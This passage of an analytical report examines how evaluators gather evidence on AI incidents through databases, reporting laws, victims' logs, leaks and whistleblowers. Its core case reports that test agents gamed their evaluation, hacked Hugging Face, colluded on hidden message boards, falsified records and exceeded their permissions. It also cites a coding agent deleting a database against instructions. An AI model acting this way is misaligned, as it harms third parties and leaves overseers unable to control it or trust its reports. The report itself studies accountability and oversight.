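They then estimated the rate from other sources. OpenAI had published the share of ChatGPT users whose conversations showed signs of suicidal planning, and information on how often its models responded well. The researchers applied these figures to estimates of all US chatbot use and arrived at about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The share with a harmful response fell from about 60% to 33%, but the number rose from 2.4 million to 4 million because use grew faster than the chatbots improved.

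This result is uncertain because it depends on other companies' chatbots and users resembling OpenAI's. The researchers gave only a 59% probability to their main conclusion, that use was rising while harm per conversation was falling. They also needed the developer's own data for the denominator and the quality of the answers. The incident databases could show that such conversations had led to tragedies, but not how common they were.

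Comparisons of incident counts between companies need similar caution. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample of US securities filers except Alphabet. Both have huge numbers of users and attract heavy press coverage, so the ranking doesn't show that their products are unusually dangerous. A later fall in recorded incidents wouldn't prove that AI had become safer, either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public attention can increase reporting as AI use grows, but that journalists may stop covering failures once they become routine.

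### What the type of disclosure explains

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled a more specialised catalogue of 487 events involving AI agents, disclosed up to early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, research papers and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record needs a source and an exact quotation that supports it, and they mark missing details as unknown. The registry excludes deepfakes, so the Grok images would not qualify.

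One curator assigned or settled the labels. A second person reviewed them all but could see the existing labels, so the review does not measure how often two people working independently would agree. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents, which gives it an interest in how risky agents appear.

The registry records whether an event harmed a real party or only showed that harm was possible. It also records how the event became public, which is a very good predictor of whether harm occurred.

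| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack, or attempted attack, in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

Researchers try to report flaws before anyone gets hurt, while failures in ordinary use often become news only after they have done damage. So the overall share of records with real harm, 38%, depends mostly on the mix of sources. If security researchers publish more next year, the share will fall even if agents cause just as much harm.

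The mix of disclosure types can also create a false pattern. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action, real harm occurred in 8% of those involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. But 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous agents came from attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, compared with 7 of the 83 on assistants. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full catalogue the same mix of disclosure types, the shares became 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. The registry therefore can't support the comparison between 8% and 54%, although some of the adjusted figures depend on too few records to prove that autonomy makes no difference.

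A single prolific publisher can also shift the results. One independent security research site was the first source for 75 of the 336 records. Removing those 75 raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31%, and removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The registry is more useful for learning what kinds of failure can happen. One record describes a coding agent on the software platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to make no changes. Such cases can reveal gaps in existing tests. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks on AI agents. Every test in the benchmark involves an attacker, whereas the registry contains 92 failures with no attacker.

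### What developers must report, and who sees it

Laws that require companies to report incidents could fill some of the gaps in voluntary databases. Mengesha and colleagues compare the main ones.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk must report to the EU's AI Office, but businesses that deploy those models need not. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) puts the reporting deadlines at 2 to 15 days. The authorities have no duty to combine the reports or publish them, and the legal definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

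California's law, SB 53, requires only a handful of developers of the most advanced models to report catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the individual reports, though the office must give the governor and legislature an anonymised summary each year from 2027. New York will have a similarly narrow law from 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents specifically.

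A mandatory report could contain much better evidence than a news article. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools an agent used, which investigators need to work out why something went wrong. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asked companies to give authorities the chain of events and a root cause analysis. But the developer writes that report, and an outside evaluator may never see it.

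Public evidence can help regulators check whether developers meet these reporting duties. An evaluator who documents a serious incident can ask the authority whether the developer reported it, even if the authority won't release the report. This works only for incidents the law covers. The Grok images would probably not have required a report in California, because they involved neither a security breach nor a loss of control and may not have met the law's threshold for catastrophic harm.

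## What can organisations harmed by an AI system reveal?

If an AI system has entered an organisation's computers, the organisation may have the activity logs that incident databases lack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face, OpenAI and invited outside investigators have all published reports, so readers can compare what each could see.

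### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that a system of autonomous AI agents had accessed some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials (passwords and digital keys). The company had logs of more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was behind the attack. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, and both guesses were wrong. From the actions recorded in the logs, the company could tell that the agents were AI, but not who had started them.

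OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes the next few days. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. Staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. Staff found credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July.

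Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion. It also told OpenAI that, in its own investigation, it had found the address of an OpenAI server and the account where the agents had stored their files. This was strong evidence of a link because Hugging Face's announcement had contained none of these details. An evaluator with a victim's logs could test a developer's version of events in the same way, by withholding a few details and checking whether the developer's records contain them.

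OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the event "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

### Did OpenAI really find out so late?

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a July Reuters report that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI's August report gives the same account and dates the discovery to 20 July, a week after the attack ended. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same order of events, but dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July instead of 17 July. Its timeline comes from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, so it isn't independent confirmation.

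The best reason to believe OpenAI's account is that Hugging Face took part in both exchanges. If OpenAI had invented a customer's enquiry on 17 July, or a conversation on 20 July about credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, Hugging Face could have contradicted it.

This supports only the claim that OpenAI hadn't connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had known for weeks that agents were misbehaving. According to its report, an internal team saw an agent in late May using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before the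 events that led to the intrusion began. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

If an evaluator had asked OpenAI on 15 July whether its agents had broken into another company, an honest employee would probably have said no. Better access to OpenAI's staff wouldn't have corrected that answer, but Hugging Face already had evidence that it was false.

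### What the two companies published in July

Three days after OpenAI's acknowledgement, neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. Later, on 27 July, Hugging Face released *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a detailed timeline that ran to 23 printed pages. The next day, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original blog post.

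Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation of where these records came from. The agents had used a computer outside both companies as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. It then matched these logs with records from its own platform.

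The victim's best evidence therefore came partly from a machine that belonged to neither the victim nor the developer. The agents had full control of that machine and could in principle have changed its logs. The match with Hugging Face's own records is a good reason to trust the logs about actions that reached its systems, but it can't confirm actions that affected only other computers. The total number of actions also doesn't measure damage, since Hugging Face found that most of them failed.

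OpenAI's seven points added facts that Hugging Face had little means of finding out. The agents had broken into four accounts on four publicly available services. The unnamed model in OpenAI's first announcement was an internal prototype, and OpenAI had since removed access to it, even for its own researchers. OpenAI also named the software product whose flaw had given the agents internet access, while Hugging Face had described the product only in general terms.

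Hugging Face's timeline relied partly on OpenAI. Forlini reports that OpenAI contributed to it, and Hugging Face cited OpenAI's blog post for what had happened inside OpenAI. If the two companies' accounts of events inside OpenAI agree, OpenAI is still the only source for them. Agreement about events inside Hugging Face is stronger evidence, because each company had some records of its own.

### What the victim could not see

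The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was marked. Outside investigators who read the agents' reasoning found that the agents could already produce the answers but wrongly believed that an automated marker would check how they had obtained those answers (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Hugging Face had believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. This was a reasonable inference from the files the agents took, and OpenAI had also described them as trying to solve the test.

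Hugging Face's logs couldn't show whether an agent was looking for answers or for the marking method, because it might copy the same files in either case. Hugging Face also couldn't reliably count the agents. The summary of its timeline refers to "the agent", while Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 700 had taken part.

Hugging Face's record starts on 9 July because it includes the agents' activity on the outside computer. Wijk and colleagues date the start of the attack on Hugging Face itself to 11 July, and OpenAI dates the compromise of its production systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the recovered actions, shows a spike on the third day, 11 July. Messages between the agents, recorded on OpenAI's systems, peaked on the same day. The match is good evidence for the date because the two companies recovered their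 records from different places.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and they agreed terms on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice in August.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation could cover, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the material the investigators read was from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

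- Which models took part?
- What instructions had the agents received?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the design of the test contribute?

METR had already published questions close to the first six, and OpenAI asked for the last one.

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them had used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The internal prototype accounted for roughly 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

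At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in their drafts that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main board, including some they already had. To check the larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They estimated that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but could read only a little over 90% of the activity because the transcripts had gaps.

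This check is reassuring about the board, but it would miss any agent that joined the attack without using the board. The earlier search for signs of intrusion may have caught such agents, and Wijk and colleagues found that only a small minority of relevant communication seemed to have taken place off the board.

The records may not be wholly accurate. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of falsification, but couldn't rule out better-hidden changes. OpenAI also copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained access that would probably have let them edit it. The investigators thought significant changes unlikely. Hugging Face's logs provide an outside check on one important point. Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents on 13 July, which matches the transcripts.

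Nobody could have read all this material in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The model was one of the two involved in the attack, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Hugging Face also used AI to analyse its logs, but the model it used, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is open-weight and had no part in the attack.

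### Were the terms too narrow?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some context about how the main model was trained and used. The published report marks these limits and states at the front that OpenAI made no other cuts important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust the investigators about this. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators.

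Critics argued that OpenAI had restricted the investigation too much. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. Other critics objected that the team was too small, that it couldn't run the model responsible for most of the activity, and that a report the developer can edit shouldn't be called independent.

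The criticism of the scope is largely right. The investigators couldn't cover the improvised message boards that agents had been using since May, or the agents' later break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems by 19 July. Greenblatt also lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation as out of scope. The team therefore couldn't check the history of missed warnings in OpenAI's report, and it didn't see the report before publication. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it was working on OpenAI's side.

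The complaint about data is weaker, because OpenAI supplied far more when the investigators pointed out what was missing. According to OpenAI, its own researchers could not use the main model either. The investigators still made important findings under these restrictions. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, wrote that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and that the investigators' report was much more revealing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI had left out the instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues outlined those instructions, including a clear rule that agents should solve each task only in the intended way.

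### Who could see what

| Subject | Hugging Face | Other affected firms | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damage inside Hugging Face | Its own platform logs, plus logs from the outside computer | Little or nothing | What the agents sent, received and stored | Not in scope, though the transcripts showed some of it |
| Which models took part | Unknown until OpenAI identified them | Unknown until OpenAI identified them | Known from test records | Known from transcripts |
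| The agents' reasons | Inferred from their actions | Little or nothing | Recorded in their reasoning | Recorded in about 1,300 transcripts |
| Earlier warnings at OpenAI | Not visible | Mostly not visible, though OpenAI had reported a flaw to the software's maker | Known, though not to everyone responsible | Almost entirely out of scope |
| When OpenAI learned of its role | The messages it received from OpenAI | Only when they were contacted | Internal alerts and staff's knowledge | Out of scope |
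| Effects on other firms | Part of the activity on the outside computer | Each firm's own records | Traces in the agents' records | Out of scope |

Only Hugging Face's records could show where unauthorised activity had occurred on its systems, which credentials it had replaced and when it had shut the agents out. OpenAI's records were needed to identify the models, explain the agents' reasoning and reconstruct the earlier warnings. The two companies could confirm that they were investigating the same attack only after comparing evidence.

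Other firms can correct mistakes about their own part in an incident. The outside computer ran on Modal Labs' cloud platform. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet and that the platform itself was not compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026). Hugging Face added a similar clarification to its timeline on 29 July.

A firm may not know it has anything to check. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the four services directly, but in its August report it identified one only as "Organization 1". OpenAI found no evidence that agents had affected that firm beyond using one customer's account. Outsiders can't ask the firm whether it agrees, because they don't know its name.

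### Victims have interests of their own

A company that has suffered a break-in wants to keep its customers' trust. In the summary of its timeline, Hugging Face stressed that the only customer content accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to cybersecurity tests. OpenAI reported that the agents also ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Both accounts can be true because the repositories belonged to Hugging Face, not its customers, but someone who read only the sentence about customers might underestimate the breach. Hugging Face also said in its first disclosure that its repairs included a system that alerts a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack had spread over a weekend, which suggests that the earlier alerts were too slow.

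Hugging Face's business may also have influenced the lessons it drew. When it first tried to analyse the attack, commercial models refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Forlini identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. An evaluator could check the refusals by giving similar logs to the same models. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers. This may be good advice, but it also suits a company that distributes open-weight models. Hugging Face also hosts spaces where AI agents work together, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that he was "not so surprised" by the OpenAI agents' collusion.

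Hugging Face's engineers could reconstruct thousands of actions, and the company chose to publish them. A smaller organisation might not notice an intrusion, and one that depends on the developer might prefer to settle the matter privately. In either case, outsiders can find the evidence only if the victim's records are public.

This happened with DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the web for unauthorised activity by AI agents. The Next Web reports that they were part of a group that found more than 15,000 edits on the wiki and traced them to OpenAI agents, which had used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks. The activity dated from May, and OpenAI had known about it for weeks. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*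 (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the activity only after Reuters published the findings on 4 September. The researchers needed neither OpenAI's permission nor a complaint from the wiki's owners, because the edits were on the open web.

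## What do leaked documents and insiders add, and how are they checked?

The edits on DseWiki were on the open web, but outsiders usually learn how a developer makes decisions only if someone leaks a document or describes what happened. Such evidence can show what a company permitted or knew, but whoever supplies it may lose their job for it.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined which answers Meta's staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's AI products, including the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, quotes a rule that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Another rule let the assistant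 write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

Reuters reviewed the document and sent Meta questions about it. Meta confirmed that the document was real, and the Reuters report mentions no other check on its authenticity. After receiving the questions, Meta removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. It had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about, and it declined to provide the updated version.

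Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the removed examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited sexualised roleplay between adults and minors. He conceded that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta's confirmation therefore established where the text came from, but not whether staff had treated those passages as the rules in force. The list of approvals suggests that they had, but direct proof would require records of how staff and contractors marked actual answers.

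### Permission and frequency are separate questions

The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. Training might have failed to remove the behaviour, a filter might have missed it, or Meta might have decided that some of it was acceptable. Any of these could produce the same conversations, so further tests could not have shown that Meta's rules allowed it. The remedy depends on the cause, because more training won't remove a behaviour that the people doing the training have been told to accept.

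The document couldn't show how often the behaviour occurred. A chatbot may seldom give an answer that its developer permits, and the document included a warning that acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". An evaluator would need to run tests from accounts registered to minors to estimate the frequency, and would need Meta's usage records to find out how many children had such conversations.

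A leaked rulebook can make those tests more informative. For example, the standards suggested that if a user asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, the system could respond with one of her holding an enormous fish. Few developers would come up with that independently, so getting that picture would be good evidence that the document had influenced the product. Not getting it would mean little, because the rules allowed this response but didn't require it. An evaluator could also test the chatbots again after Meta removed the passages on children. If their responses didn't change, either the new rules hadn't reached the models or the old ones had never had much effect.

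On 15 August 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired a Senate subcommittee on crime, asked Meta for much of what the leak lacked. His letter, which his office published in *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025), demanded every draft and final version of the standards by 19 September, including regional variants and earlier and later policies. He also wanted enforcement guides, incident logs and documents showing who had decided to revise the rules, and when. The versions could show whether the passages on children were long-standing or recent, and the logs would give some evidence of how often the behaviour occurred. A company doesn't have to answer a senator's letter, but a congressional committee can follow it with a subpoena, a power that outside evaluators lack.

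The wording of the leak also changed in the retelling, as it did with the Grok counts. Reuters had quoted two separate examples, a remark about a child's "youthful form" and a compliment to a shirtless eight-year-old. In his letter, Hawley combined them into one comment about an eight-year-old. In the headline of his press release, he accused Meta of training chatbots to "target" children, but the passages Reuters quoted were about what the chatbots were allowed to say.

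### How to tell whether a leak is real

Reuters could easily verify the document because Meta confirmed it. If a company refuses to comment, an evaluator has to rely on other checks.

The evaluator should first trace the document's origin, starting with how the source got it. In 2004, the US broadcaster CBS aired memos about President George W. Bush's military service and then admitted that it couldn't show they were genuine. Its source had supplied only copies and had misled CBS about where he got them. A source with a good reason to have a document, such as a contractor who used it at work, is more credible than one who can't explain why they have it.

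Metadata, the information that a file carries about its author, dates and edits, can support the source's account or expose a careless forgery. Anyone with ordinary software can change most of it, however, so it is weak evidence against a careful forgery. Emails can be harder to forge because many mail servers add a digital signature to each message they send, under a standard called DKIM, and the company publishes the key needed to check it. With the complete original message, an evaluator can confirm that the company's server signed it and that nobody has since altered the signed parts, even if the company denies writing it. A screenshot doesn't carry the signature, and a message that never left the company may not have one.

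Then the evaluator can compare the contents with known facts. A wrong job title, or a product name that the company adopted only later, may reveal a forgery. Finding no such errors is weaker evidence that the document is real, since a forger can look up public details. Length used to be better evidence, because few people would invent 200 pages of plausible rules, but a language model can now produce them in minutes. The most useful details are those that nobody outside the company knew when the evaluator received the file, but that somebody later confirms.

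A second source helps if that person saw the document independently. The evaluator should ask them to describe it before showing them anything. Hugging Face could make a similar check by comparing OpenAI's records with details that Hugging Face had never published. Two employees who received the same forwarded copy can confirm that it circulated, but not that the first sender left it unchanged.

Finally, the evaluator can ask the company whether a document is authentic. An embarrassing admission, like Meta's, is very strong evidence that it is. A refusal to comment is weak evidence either way, and a specific denial is a reason to check again.

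But asking can expose the source. In 2017, The Intercept gave the US government a copy of a leaked intelligence report to check that it was genuine. Creases in the copy suggested that somebody had printed the report, and investigators found that only six people had done so. One of them, Reality Winner, went to prison. An evaluator can reduce this risk by sending retyped passages instead of the file. The company may also change its live document after hearing the questions, as Meta did. Before asking, the evaluator should therefore save the leaked copy and give a third party its hash, a short string calculated from the file that changes if anybody edits the file. The third party can later use the hash to confirm that the evaluator hasn't altered the copy since, though not that the document is genuine.

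### A genuine document can still mislead

After Meta removed the passages on children, two authentic versions of its standards existed, so a leak of only the later one could have made Reuters' report look false. Leaking an early draft could also have embarrassed Meta over rules it had never adopted. An evaluator needs to know which version a leaked document is, when it applied and who had to follow it. If they can't find this out, they should claim less, for example only that the rule appeared in one internal version.

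Selective leaking is harder to detect because the evaluator can't see what was left out. The evaluator can check the leaked documents for references to others, ask the source for the messages before and after, and ask the company for anything missing. If the company says a document is incomplete but won't provide the rest, it hasn't shown that the missing part would change the evaluator's conclusion.

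Insiders' recollections have similar limits. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 House Democrats cited New York Times reporting on OpenAI. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had reportedly warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule.

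If accurate, this account covers the history of warnings that METR and Redwood's investigation had to leave out. It would show that executives had heard the concern, but not that better monitoring would have stopped the attack. The lawmakers added that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter hadn't mentioned the warnings, an omission they could check themselves. They did not independently confirm the warnings, so the evidence for them still comes from the newspaper's sources.

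### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later, the three published a letter disputing this.

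The three described different conversations with OpenAI. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood, wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

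Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) relays her explanation from TechCrunch that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that IT hadn't acted on her request to remove it, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that the three researchers had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo praised their work and agreed with their recommendations on outside assessment and on keeping models monitorable. The researchers denied being the source of a September article in The Information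 about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor.

Neither account is easy to test. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled information and broke policies, but it hasn't published the information or identified the policies, and METR declined to comment to NPR. The descriptions of what OpenAI told the researchers come from the researchers. Korbak may have reported his dismissal accurately without knowing everything OpenAI had found. Wang says her case concerns access to an inbox, so evidence that clears or incriminates one of the three wouldn't settle the other two cases.

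Constantin also writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, so it isn't evidence of a leak. But it may have deleted messages that could have shown what the researchers shared, which would make it harder for OpenAI to prove a leak or for the researchers to disprove one.

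The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They requested answers by 13 November.

### When an authorised contact becomes a leak

OpenAI had invited METR, and Korbak was the technical contact, so he clearly had permission to discuss the incident with METR, though that permission may not have covered every subject or document. The investigation had agreed dates and seven agreed questions. If an investigator asked about something just outside them, an employee might answer to avoid a misunderstanding, and the company's lawyers might later call the answer a leak. The lawyers might also object if the employee used a personal phone, even if the same words would have been acceptable from a company account.

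The researchers' letter, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, describes internal policies that "were being developed in real time" during the investigation. The researchers say Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing materials. This is a reasonable precaution, but it works only if he and OpenAI agreed about which details were sensitive. A different department that reviews the messages months later may also give little weight to a manager's informal approval.

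OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. In a podcast interview discussed in *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, Aschenbrenner said he had sent three outside researchers a document of safety ideas for feedback, after removing what he considered sensitive, and that colleagues often did the same. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, so if his account is right, the dispute was over whether that line was confidential.

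An evaluator can protect its contacts by asking the developer to state in writing, before work starts, who may share what, and through which channel. Both sides should keep copies of the messages. But these terms don't make an official contact a confidential source, and an employee who knows that the company can read every message is less likely to mention something the company would rather hide.

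The dismissals may discourage contact even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Employees who don't know which act got their colleagues fired have a reason to avoid outsiders altogether. The three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, though nobody has measured this. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the researchers also feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with independent auditors. That hasn't happened so far, since OpenAI announced in mid-November that METR would be one of its embedded assessors.

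### What secrecy law allows

Most employees of AI developers sign confidentiality agreements, and a company can dismiss or sue those who break them. Trade-secret law also restricts what employees can disclose. In the United States, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A model's architecture would often qualify. Evidence that a developer skipped a safety test might not, but the document containing it may also include trade secrets.

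The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in a sealed court filing, or in confidence to a government official or lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An evaluator such as METR is not an official and usually not a lawyer, so this immunity usually doesn't cover disclosures to it. The evaluator may also be liable if it acquires a secret when it knows, or should know, that someone breached a duty to keep it. Encouraging an employee to break a confidentiality agreement is legally riskier than receiving an unsolicited document, because the Act counts inducing the breach as an improper means of acquiring a secret.

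The US Constitution gives some protection to publishers of leaked material. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected broadcasters who had aired an illegally recorded call about a public issue but had taken no part in the recording. The case didn't involve trade secrets, so an evaluator can't assume that a court would extend this protection to publishing a developer's technical documents.

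Confidentiality agreements can also restrict opinions. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. Whistleblower laws protect such people only in narrower circumstances.

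### Which whistleblowers the law protects

| Law | Status | Whom it protects | Who may receive the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Applies since 2 August 2026, through national laws | Current and former workers, contractors and others with a work connection | The employer, public authorities and, in some cases, the public |
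| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill; not yet law in August 2026 | Employees; a later version adds contractors | The employer, federal agencies and Congress |

None of these specifically protects a confidential disclosure to a private evaluator.

SB 53 protects an employee who reasonably believes that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises the first test because a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The second test is more useful for checking developers' claims because the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A covered employee who knows that such a statement is false can therefore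 tell the attorney general, and the company can't use a contract to prevent it.

The law covers few people, however. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a false claim may not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law may protect them if they report that the company broke the law.

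The EU rules cover more people but concern breaches of law, such as failing to report a serious incident as the AI Act requires. A worker can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, and the EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The rules protect going public only under certain conditions, for example if an authority has failed to act in time or the worker reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. A private message to an evaluator is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure, so the worker may have less protection than if they had gone public. An employee dismissed in California would also find it hard to use these rules to challenge the dismissal.

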